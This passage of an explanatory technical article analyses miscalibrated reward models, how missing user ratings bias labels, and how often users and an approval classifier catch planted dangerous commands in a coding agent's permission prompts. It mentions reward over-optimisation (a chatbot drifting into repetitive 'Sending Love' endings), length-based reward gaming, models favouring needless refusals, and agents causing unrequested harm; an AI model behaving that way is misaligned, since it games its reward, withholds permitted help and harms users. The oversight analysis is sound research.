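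Results on a second benchmark, ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first mistake in a solution or recognise that there is none, fit this interpretation. On problems from the MATH dataset, PRISM raised the share of wrong solutions in which the first mistake was found from 67.0% to 72.6%, but lowered the share of correct solutions recognised as correct from 91.1% to 82.0%. The F1 score, which combines the two, rose by 0.6 points on one of the benchmark's four sets of problems and fell by 0.2 to 1.9 points on the other three.

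The improvement on PRMBench was concentrated in detecting redundant and circular steps, where the score rose from 52.1 to 59.7. The score for detecting unsound steps stayed at 71.0. This pattern would be expected because the artificial wrong steps used in training are steps that come too early, which represent some kinds of mistake much better than others.

### Wrong steps labelled correct

Faulty labels could instead explain why the reward models accept wrong steps. Human labels are expensive, so many developers have a language model finish the solution several times from a given step. In this method, known as Monte Carlo estimation, they usually label the step correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. But a good model may repair an earlier mistake and reach the right answer, so the wrong step is labelled correct.

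*Athena* measured how often such labels match the human ones on a sample from PRM800K. With eight attempts per step, 78.2% of a weak model's labels and 83.4% of a strong model's matched. When the researchers kept only the steps on which both models agreed, 94.1% matched. They also tried a model trained to reason at length, which recovers from mistakes more often. Labels based on its attempts marked more than 98% of steps as correct, and this extreme imbalance came largely from wrong labels.

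In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of improving such labels. They trained the same base model three times on 128,000 solutions. The first version used Monte Carlo labels. For the second, another language model looked for attempts that had repaired the step, and the researchers stopped counting these as evidence that the step was correct. For the third, they also retrained the model in several rounds, replacing any label that differed strongly from the model's prediction. The table shows the results for MATH problems in ProcessBench.

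| Labels | Mistake found, wrong solutions | Accepted, correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 21.5% | 77.8% |
| Repaired steps corrected | 41.9% | 78.5% |
| Repaired steps corrected, then retrained in rounds | 55.2% | 79.8% |

With better labels, the model found far more mistakes and also accepted slightly more correct solutions. A change in base rate alone would have shifted every score in the same direction, so one column would have risen and the other fallen. The better labels therefore improved the model's ability to tell correct steps from wrong ones. At least where the labels are automatic, this is stronger evidence that mislabelling causes models to accept mistakes than any of the results above are that imbalance does.

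*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) provides direct evidence that some process reward models are badly calibrated. It compared their scores for partial solutions with how often those solutions led to the right answer, and the scores were consistently too high. The gap was larger when a weaker language model had written the solution and when the problems were harder. A difference in base rates would produce this pattern, since weak models fail more often, especially on hard problems. But a simple correction may not be enough. In tests on problems with images, *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) found that temperature scaling and two other ways of recalibrating finished scores gave only limited improvement.

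### Tests of rebalancing

*Athena* also tested rebalancing on a reward model trained on about 5,000 solutions to problems with text and images. The researchers repeated the training solutions that contained wrong steps, then used the reward model to choose the best of eight answers to each of the 1,000 problems in the MathVista benchmark. Accuracy was 74.8% without repetition, 75.2% when these solutions appeared twice or five times, and 74.9% when they appeared ten times.

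The gain of 0.4 percentage points, or four problems in a thousand, could easily be due to chance, even though the researchers averaged five runs. Repeating a whole solution also repeats its correct steps, so the balance of step labels changed less than the number of copies suggests.

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) also found no benefit from balancing the labels. Its reward model judges whether a response satisfies a stated principle, such as clarity, and 64.6% of the training labels were "yes". Deleting examples until "yes" and "no" were equally common for each principle lowered the model's score from 83.6 to 81.5 on one benchmark and left it at 76.3 on another. This removed more than half of the training data, which may explain the drop.

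However, neither experiment could have detected a pure base-rate error. Both tested how the reward model ranked answers to the same question, and such an error does not change that ranking.

### When a constant shift matters

Training at the wrong base rate adds a constant c to every log-odds. If two answers have log-odds s₁ and s₂, their difference after the shift is (s₁ + c) − (s₂ + c) = s₁ − s₂, so the shift does no harm when a developer compares two answers or picks the highest-scoring one. The same is true when each solution is given the score of its worst step, as in *Athena*, because the shift doesn't change which step is worst.

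The shift also cancels, exactly or nearly, in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The language model writes several answers to a question, and the training software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the reward is the log-odds, as in *RLBFF*, adding c to every reward also adds c to the average, so the result doesn't change.

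If the reward is a probability, the cancellation is only approximate. Suppose three answers have a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of being right. Their normalised rewards are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A reward model that overstates the odds sevenfold, roughly the ratio of correct to wrong steps in PRM800K, scores them 64%, 88% and 97%. The normalised rewards become −1.36, 0.36 and 1.01. The order is the same, but training now reinforces the middle answer, whose normalised reward should be zero.

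All of this holds only if the shift is the same for every answer being compared. If scores are inflated more for a weak language model than for a strong one, ranking their answers together will favour the weak model.

A fixed threshold does not have this protection. When the odds are seven times too high, a step with a 50% chance of being correct scores 88%, and a threshold of 0.5 accepts any step with at least a 12.5% chance of being correct. A developer who uses the scores to stop bad solutions early, or to send doubtful steps to a person, would need to apply prior correction or change the threshold.

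A constant shift in step scores can also change how solutions rank when the scores are combined. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities to estimate the chance that every step is correct. Suppose one solution has a single doubtful step, with a 50% chance of being correct, and its other steps are certain to be correct. Another has seven steps with a 90% chance each. The products are 50% and 48%, so the first solution is better. If the estimated odds for each step are seven times too high, the products become 88% and 90%, and the second solution wins. In Lightman and colleagues' tests, using the lowest step score instead of the product made little difference, giving the right answer for 77.6% of problems rather than 78.2%.

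Adding up the log-odds of the steps would be riskier, because each step would contribute an extra c, and a ten-step solution would gain 5c over a five-step one. A language model trained on this reward could increase its reward by writing more steps. Subtracting the group average would not remove this incentive, because the answers in a group differ in length.

Inflated scores can also change which answer wins a weighted vote. In their best-of-N tests, Agrawal and colleagues added up the scores of all solutions that reached the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions that score 20% each give one answer, and a single solution that scores 70% gives another. The second answer wins by 0.7 to 0.6. If the odds for each solution are seven times too high, the first wins by 1.91 to 0.94. As all the scores approach 100%, the method approaches an ordinary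 majority vote.

### The ceiling on best-of-N

A verifier that accepts wrong answers also limits what a developer can gain from generating more answers. Suppose the developer generates N answers, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the developer picks an accepted answer at random. Let p be the chance that a generated answer is right, α the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and β the share of right answers that it rejects.

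The chance that the verifier accepts a given answer is

$$q = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha$$

The chance that it accepts at least one of N answers is 1 − (1 − q)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows. From then on, the developer always has an accepted answer to submit, and the chance that it is right is the share of accepted answers that are right:

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}$$

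If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the ceiling simplifies to p/(p + (1 − p)α), the form Agrawal and colleagues give. Further attempts cannot raise this ceiling, which for p = 0.2 is about 27% at α = 0.693 and about 35% at α = 0.471.

When some wrong answers are accepted (α > 0), rejecting right answers lowers the cap on performance, because it leaves a larger share of wrong answers among those accepted. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that accepted wrong answers set the cap and rejected right answers only slow progress towards it, but they prove the second claim only for α = 0, when every accepted answer is right. The table shows how rejecting right answers lowers the cap for p = 0.2. The first two rows use the step error rates from PRMBench, and the last two use invented rates.

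| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Ceiling if β were 0 | Actual ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69.3% (original model) | 4.6% | 26.5% | 25.6% |
| 47.1% (PRISM) | 12.7% | 34.7% | 31.7% |
| 47.1% | 50% | 34.7% | 21.0% |
| 1% | 50% | 96.2% | 92.6% |

The higher false alarm rate cancels about a quarter of PRISM's gain. In the third row, the verifier is hardly better than choosing an answer at random. The ceiling depends on the ratio (1 − β)/α, so a stricter verifier raises it only if α falls by a larger proportion than the share of right answers accepted. A verifier that accepts only 1% of wrong answers can reject half of the right ones and still have a high ratio of 50.

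With a lenient verifier, more attempts also soon stop helping much. At PRISM's error rates and p = 0.2, the chance of a right answer is 30.6% with four attempts and 31.7% with unlimited attempts.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that taking a majority vote over several of the verifier's verdicts lowers the ceiling if it increases accepted wrong answers by a larger factor than accepted right ones. If repeated verdicts on the same answer were independent, which they are not, a majority of three would raise α from 69.3% to 77.6% for the original model, because it accepts most wrong answers. The ceiling would fall from 25.6% to 24.3%. With PRISM's rates, the ceiling would rise from 31.7% to 34.3%.

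The formula uses error rates for whole answers, while PRMBench measures them for single steps. The ceilings in the first two rows still hold if the verifier accepts an answer only when it accepts every step, its errors on different steps are independent, and each wrong answer has one wrong step and the same number of steps as a right one. The factors for the other steps then cancel. Wrong answers with several wrong steps would be easier to reject, which would raise the ceilings.

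The formula also assumes that every problem has the same p. In practice, easy problems yield a right answer within a few attempts, and the hard ones that remain have a low p and therefore a low ceiling. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that accepted answers were more often wrong on problems where the language model needed many attempts to produce one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports the same pattern for computer programs that passed incomplete tests. If the penalty for submitting a wrong program is high enough, the best number of attempts can be zero.

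Most importantly, many developers submit the highest-scoring answer, not a random one from those above a threshold. The limit then depends on what share of the top-scoring answers are right. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) therefore analyses selection using the verifier's whole trade-off between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. For one trigonometry problem that Lightman and colleagues picked as an example, only 0.1% of the generated solutions were right, yet the highest-scoring of 1,860 was one of them. If a yes-or-no verifier had accepted every right solution and 1% of the wrong ones, a random accepted solution would have been right at most 9% of the time.

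## Reward models trained on users' ratings and silence

Most chatbot users never rate an answer. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) estimate that 0.5% to 5% of interactions in deployed products receive feedback. Whether most answers count as acceptable therefore depends on how the developer interprets a missing rating.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are bad. Satisfied users rate 5% of the time and dissatisfied users 10%, and all of them rate honestly. The developer receives 45 thumbs up, 10 thumbs down, and no rating for the other 945 answers.

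| Treatment of silence | Answers counted as bad | Apparent share of bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 10 of 55 | 18% |
| Counted as approval | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| Counted as disapproval | 955 of 1,000 | 95.5% |
| (Truth) | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |

Ignoring silence makes bad answers look more common than they are, because dissatisfied users are twice as likely to rate as satisfied ones. Counting silence as approval mislabels 90 of the 100 bad answers. A silent user may not have judged the answer at all, unlike an overseer who sees a dangerous action and approves it.

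### Weighting each rating by its chance of being given

Inverse-propensity weighting counts each rating as several answers, to make up for similar answers that nobody rated. A good answer had a 5% chance of getting a thumbs up, so each thumbs up counts as 1/0.05 = 20 answers, and a bad answer had a 10% chance of getting a thumbs down, so each thumbs down counts as 1/0.10 = 10. The 45 thumbs up then represent 900 good answers and the 10 thumbs down represent 100 bad ones, which match the true counts. With only 55 ratings, the 95% interval for the share of bad answers would still run from about 5% to 18%.

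A developer who picks answers for review sets each answer's chance of being labelled, but with volunteered ratings the developer has to guess that chance. If the developer assumes that dissatisfied users rate 20% of the time and satisfied users 5%, each thumbs down counts as 5 bad answers, and the developer estimates that 5.3% of all answers are bad. If the developer assumes that both groups rate 5% of the time, the estimate is 18%, the same as from ignoring unrated answers.

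Those two mistakes show up in the weighted totals, which are 950 and 1,100 instead of 1,000. But guessed rating rates of 6% for satisfied users and 4% for dissatisfied ones give a total of 1,000, with 250 bad answers. The ratings are compatible with any share of bad answers from 1%, if every dissatisfied user complained, to 95.5%, if every satisfied user gave a thumbs up. Reviewing a random sample of the unrated answers would narrow this range. In a sample of 200, reviewers should find about 19 bad ones.

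### Effects on a classifier's scores

A classifier trained only on the rated answers would estimate the odds that an answer is bad at twice their true value. If the users who rate answers are otherwise typical, this error is a shift in the base rate, and subtracting ln 2 from the predicted log-odds corrects it.

A classifier trained with silence counted as approval predicts the chance of a thumbs down, which here is a tenth of the true risk that the answer is bad. An answer that is certain to be bad therefore scores 10%. Dividing every score by 0.1 corrects this. Prior correction can't, because it shifts every score's log-odds by the same amount, and the error in log-odds grows with the risk.

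Neither repair works if users complain about some kinds of bad answer more than others. Suppose they complain about 20% of unhelpful refusals but only 1% of subtle factual errors. A refusal with a 20% chance of being unhelpful would have a 4% chance of drawing a complaint, and a medical answer with a 60% chance of being subtly wrong would have a 0.6% chance, so the medical answer would rank as safer despite being more likely to be bad.

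In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages got one, and the rest counted as zeros. The researchers oversampled messages with hearts so that they made up 10% of a million training examples, which multiplied the odds of a heart by 111. A message with an average chance of a heart should therefore score about 10% instead of 0.1%.

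Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. Correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, so this result supports using them to compare versions but not treating them as probabilities.

The reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, since users rarely give them hearts. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias. Training the chatbot with the largest weight they tested on hearts raised the rate of hearts from live users by 28%, but it lowered the scores from the helpfulness and safety reward models. Optimising too hard for hearts also led to repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

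### A Bayesian estimate from sparse ratings

Morandi and Viswanathan replace single guesses about response rates with ranges. Their method groups conversations by topic and estimates, for each topic, the share of good answers, the chance that a satisfied user responds and the chance that a dissatisfied user responds. There are only two useful figures for each topic, the share of answers rated and the share of ratings that are positive, so many combinations of the three estimates fit the data equally well.

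The method has to rely on prior assumptions. It assumes that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time, most plausibly between 4% and 11%, and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond, most plausibly between 1.4 and 4.6 times. It makes no strong assumption about the share of good answers.

The researchers tested this on UltraFeedback, a public collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. They counted answers scoring 7 or more as good, which was 62.5% of them. They hid these labels and simulated user ratings for 10,232 answers on 18 topics, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones.

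| Method | Estimated share of good answers | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings alone | 26.2% | 36 |
| Weighting by each topic's response rate | 37.9% | 25 |
| Bayesian model, weak priors | 30.0% | 32 |
| Bayesian model, informative priors | 54.8% | 8 |

Weighting did poorly because it assumed that satisfied and dissatisfied users responded at the same rate within each topic. The informative model's 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%. In 50 repetitions with different simulated response patterns, the interval always contained the true value, but its median width was 40 percentage points.

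The priors were also close to the simulated values. Satisfied users' simulated response rates averaged 7%, the centre of the prior, and the typical ratio between the two groups' response rates was about 3.2, close to the assumed 2.5. When both groups were equally likely to respond, the informative model was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the ratings alone.

To set the priors for a new product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming that half of its answers are good and calculating the response rates from the counts of thumbs up and down. They argue that this does little harm if the true share is between 30% and 70%. In the example with 1,000 answers, where 90% are good, this method gives response rates of 9% for satisfied users and 2% for dissatisfied ones. Weighting by those rates gives 500 good and 500 bad answers, the same split that was assumed at the start. The method is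 therefore unsuitable when bad answers are rare. Even without this problem, errors of several percentage points would be much larger than a base rate of 1%.

### Treating silence as unlabelled

Users also show approval indirectly, for example by copying an answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat an answer that nobody copied as unlabelled instead of bad. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to act. One network estimates p, the probability that the user likes the answer, and another estimates t, the probability that the user acts. The probability that a user liked an answer they did not copy is then

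$$\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

In casual conversation people rarely copy anything, so t might be 0.1. If p is 0.9, an uncopied answer still has an 89% chance of having been liked. If t were 0.8, as it might be for factual questions, the chance would be 64%. Training counts each copied answer as liked and splits each uncopied one between "liked" and "disliked" in these proportions. It then updates both networks and recalculates the split.

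Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss equals, on average, the loss from users' true preferences, provided the proportions are right. But the data determine only the product of p and t. If users copy 9% of a certain kind of answer, they may like 90% of those answers and copy 10% of the ones they like, or like 10% and copy 90% of those. The formulas treat p and t symmetrically, so swapping the two estimates would fit the data equally well.

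The experiments used three datasets with known ratings and simulated which ratings a developer would see. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explains.

| Dataset | Silence as disapproval | Best existing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

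Existing methods achieved about 85% of the improvement. As the paper describes it, the simulation hid liked answers at random, so it did not reproduce the differences between kinds of conversation that motivated ImplicitRM. With random hiding, a model that counts silence as disapproval should score every answer at the same fraction of its true value. Dividing by that fraction might have closed much of the gap, but the comparison doesn't include this correction.

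The researchers then used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter language model for safety. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests, 92.6% of its responses were safe when it was trained with ImplicitRM, 90.6% with the best alternative, and 83.8% with a reward model that counted silence as disapproval. But the simulated users approved of safe answers, while Meta's users rarely rewarded refusals.

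### Labels from the next message

A user who doesn't rate an answer may still reveal an opinion of it in their next message. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Counting the neutral messages as approval would label 17% of the answers bad, while dropping them would label 94% of the remaining answers bad.

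For the full dataset, the researchers used five categories: explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The classifier labelled a message neutral unless there was strong evidence for another category. The researchers then relabelled a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a positive one within two turns of the same conversation. This added about 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29%. They judged the rule correct for 90% of a sample of only 20 messages.

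They dropped the remaining neutral messages, leaving 186,000 examples. Based on the published figures, about 30% of these were positive and 70% negative. A developer who read the reward model's output as the probability that a user is dissatisfied would therefore overestimate dissatisfaction in ordinary traffic, unless most users who moved on to something else were also unhappy.

The researchers also used the language model to find complaints about justified refusals, and corrected 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset. With these corrections, the smaller of their two reward models scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% without them. But the corrections changed how the model scored refusals in general, and its accuracy at scoring a helpful answer above a needless refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

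WildReward's expected calibration error of 2.76% comes from a test in which the model chooses the better of two answers. Peng and colleagues used Platt scaling to turn the gap between the two scores into a confidence, fitting it on half of the test data and measuring the error on the other half. Every pair contains one better and one worse answer, so the test has no rare class. An error that raised both scores equally would also go undetected, because it would leave the gap unchanged. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model can recognise a rare harmful answer or estimate its risk.

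### KTO's class weights

Developers can also train a language model on such labels directly, without a reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that needs only single answers marked desirable or undesirable. Let r be the logarithm of how much likelier the model now finds an answer than it did before training, and let z₀ be an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall. The losses are

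$$\lambda_D\,[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))] \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_U\,[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))]$$

for desirable and undesirable answers, where σ is the logistic function and β controls how soon the effect of an example levels off. Training makes desirable answers likelier and undesirable ones less likely. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each class counts.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that training generally works best when the desirable examples have 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. If silence counts as approval, the example has 990 desirable answers and 10 undesirable ones, so each complaint should weigh as much as 66 to 99 approvals. They add that undesirable examples may need even more weight in tasks such as preventing toxicity.

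They tested the opposite imbalance by discarding up to 90% of the desirable examples, which left as many as ten undesirable examples for each desirable one, and raised λ_D to compensate. The resulting model still did better than one trained on the full set of paired preferences.

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) later tested imbalance in both directions. It adapted KTO to a model that generates text by filling in masked words, and gave desirable and undesirable examples equal total weight. Removing desirable examples hurt performance much more than removing undesirable ones, so equal weights did not make up for the lost examples. This offers limited reassurance to a developer with few rejections, because the researchers measured how often a judge preferred the new model's answers to the original's, which would hardly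 register a rare harm. They left a principled choice of weights to future work. *From Baselines to Preferences* (2026), which compares KTO with two related methods on mental-health texts, also warns that such methods can be very sensitive to the balance of classes.

Weights also cannot correct wrong labels. Of the 990 answers marked desirable, 90 are bad. If the 10 complaints cover the same kinds of mistake as those 90 and each has a weight of 99, their total weight is 990, far more than the 90 for the mislabelled answers. But if users never notice a certain kind of mistake, every example of it is marked desirable, and KTO will make that mistake more likely whatever the weights.

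## Permission prompts that users almost always approve

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

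An approval rate of 97% doesn't show whether anyone reads the prompts, because a careful overseer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. Many users have also turned off some or all prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Counting automatic approvals as a user's judgment of each action would be the same mistake as treating a chatbot user's silence as approval.

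### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

To find out how much users miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also tested its automated approval classifier on the same commands.

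The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The published counts give the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers did even worse on the commands that the classifier allowed, blocking 5% of them. So adding the tester's verdict to the classifier's would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

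Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. Either way, long sessions can't be the main problem, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

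The tasks were artificial, and the testers had no code or data of their own to lose. A developer working on a real database might read the prompts more carefully. All the planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the study provides little evidence about borderline ones, and Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. These limits matter more than sampling error, which is small with this many testers (the 95% interval for the 13.6% is 11.6% to 15.8%).

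Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the classifier. Users chose which mode to use, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

### Why people miss rare targets

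Psychologists have studied a similar failure, called the low-prevalence effect, since 2005, when Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did. In a later experiment with x-ray images of luggage, which Wolfe describes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, volunteers missed about 20% of guns and knives when half of the bags contained one and about 40% when 2% did. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a game who looked for 78 kinds of illegal item spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

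Experts are also prone to missing rare targets. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work were found by all six. The second reading also differed in taking place in a laboratory, but radiologists would presumably try harder when they believe the patients are real.

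Several explanations for why people miss rare targets could also apply to someone clicking through permission prompts. People who rarely find a target search less thoroughly and want stronger evidence before they report one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* attributes some misses to a habit of pressing the same button, which leads people to answer "absent" too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, repeatedly asked 60 people whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. In most of their analyses, wandering attention accounted for most of the effect of low prevalence.

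The effect may not carry over fully to permission prompts. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found it only when participants learned after each image whether they had been right. Without this feedback, the effect disappeared and may have reversed slightly. A developer who approves a harmful command may never find out that it was harmful. But Dewis and colleagues found the effect without giving feedback, so the role of feedback seems to depend on the task. Rarity alone is also unlikely to explain why the testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, since the radiologists caught 70% of cancers at a base rate of 1%.

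People may pay closer attention for a short time after they see an agent fail. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people working with an AI agent resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the two. The numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive.

If overseers do miss a larger share of harmful actions when those actions are rarer, their labels will get worse as the agent improves. Suppose that unacceptable actions fall from 1% to 0.1% of the total, and the share that the overseer catches falls from 70% to 40%. Rejections per 100,000 actions then fall from 700 to 40, which makes the agent look 17.5 times safer when it is only 10 times safer.

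Asking several people doesn't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining annotators' judgements usually lowered the miss rate, but not in a condition where 10% of the images were targets and individual annotators missed more than half of them. If three overseers each missed 86.4% of dangerous commands independently, a majority vote would miss 95%. Blocking whatever any one of them rejected would lower this to 64%, but would also cause more needless blocks.

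### Approvals as training labels

Suppose a developer trained a classifier on verdicts like the testers'. Anthropic's own classifier is instead a general language model that follows written rules and was not trained on users' approvals.

Let p be the true probability that an action is unacceptable. Assume that the overseer rejects a share s of unacceptable actions, whatever kind they are, and never rejects an acceptable one. The probability of a rejection is then

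$$g = s \times p$$

A model perfectly calibrated to the labels learns g, the probability that a user rejects an action. If users reject only 13.6% of unacceptable actions (s = 13.6%), the model understates every risk by a factor of 7.4. A developer who blocks every action with a score above 1% would then let through actions with a true risk of up to 7.4%. In the record of 100,000 actions with 100 rejections, there would be about 735 unacceptable actions, 635 of them approved.

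The correction is to divide by s, as Elkan and Noto (2008) proved in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* for a similar problem. They wanted to find proteins that belonged in a specialised database, using a list of known members but no list of non-members. In a test on artificial data, they labelled only 20% of the 500 members of one class and treated everything else as the other class. Where there were many data points, the corrected classifier's boundary was close to that of a classifier trained on the full labels.

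They estimated s by averaging the classifier's scores for labelled examples held out of training. In the demonstration this gave 19.3%, close to the true 20%. But the method assumes that the class of each labelled example is certain from its features. If the average risk of the rejected actions, given their features, were only 40%, the estimate of s would be 5.4% instead of 13.6%, and dividing by that estimate would overstate every risk by a factor of 2.5.

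As with the chatbot ratings, prior correction can't repair this error, and neither can resampling. The table shows the result if a developer somehow knows the true base rate and multiplies the odds by 7.4 to match it.

| True risk | Score learned from the labels | After prior correction | After dividing by s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 6.8% | 35% | 50% |
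| 90% | 12.2% | 51% | 90% |
| 100% | 13.6% | 54% | 100% |

Prior correction works for low risks, where odds and probabilities are almost the same, but it gives an action that is certain to cause harm a probability of only about 50%. Copying the rejections doesn't change the labels on the 635 unacceptable actions that the overseer approved. Reviewing the approvals again, as Saunders and colleagues did with their Road Runner labels, would correct them, but a random sample of 1,000 approvals would contain only about six of these actions.

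### Rejections of acceptable actions

Real users also reject acceptable actions, for instance because they would rather do the job another way. If users rejected 13.6% of unacceptable actions and nothing else, a 3% rejection rate would mean that 22% of the actions they were asked about were unacceptable, which is hard to believe.

Let w be the share of acceptable actions that the overseer rejects. Elkan and Noto's proof starts from a general expression that has room for this term, although they set it to zero. Keeping it gives

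$$g = s\,p + w\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{g-w}{s-w}$$

Suppose 1% of 100,000 actions are unacceptable and users reject 3% of all actions. They reject 136 of the 1,000 unacceptable actions and 2,864 of the 99,000 acceptable ones. So w, the share of acceptable actions that users reject, is 2.9%, and fewer than one rejection in 20 is of an unacceptable action. A model calibrated to these rejections scores a harmless action at 2.9%, an action with a 1% risk of being unacceptable at 3.0%, and one with a 50% risk at 8.2%, so its scores overstate low risks and understate high ones.

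The formula can undo this in principle, but small errors in w cause large errors in the corrected risk. If the developer believed w was 2.7%, the corrected risk for a score of 3.0% would be 2.8%, almost three times too high. As w approaches s, the denominator approaches zero and the labels carry less and less information about which actions are unacceptable. If w is larger than s, the model ranks acceptable actions as riskier than unacceptable ones.

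### Dangers that overseers notice less often

As with complaints about chatbot answers, dividing by a single s fails when users notice some dangers more easily than others. Suppose package installations usually come early in a session, when users catch 17% of dangerous commands, and software deployments come after 50 prompts, when they catch 5%. A deployment would then have to be more than three times as risky as an installation to get a higher score.

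In this example, the developer could record the number of earlier prompts and divide each score by the rate for that number. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, call a labelling probability that depends on the item a propensity score, and they say that further assumptions are needed when it is unknown. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) describes a way to learn the propensity scores and the classifier from the same data. This method did better in tests than assuming a constant s.

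Without such assumptions, the labels can't show whether an action is rarely dangerous or users rarely notice its danger, just as ImplicitRM's data could not separate liking an answer from being inclined to copy it. If users never notice a kind of harm, s is zero for that kind, so dividing by s is impossible.

### Planting test items

A developer can measure s by planting actions it knows are unacceptable and counting how many the overseer rejects. Evans and colleagues suggested auditing radiologists in this way. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that airports in many countries already do something similar. Software adds fake threats to x-ray images of passengers' bags and tells screeners immediately when they have found one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard need further training.

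Estimating s precisely takes many planted items. If overseers rejected 7 of 50, the estimate would be 14%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 26%, so the correction factor for the scores could be anywhere from about 4 to 14. Estimating s separately for different kinds of action would take this many items for each kind.

Planting can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 images. Adding 50 images known to contain a T, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the other Ts. Further experiments suggested that the students improved because targets seemed more common, and not because of feedback alone. With two kinds of target, the benefit for each grew with its share of the planted images.

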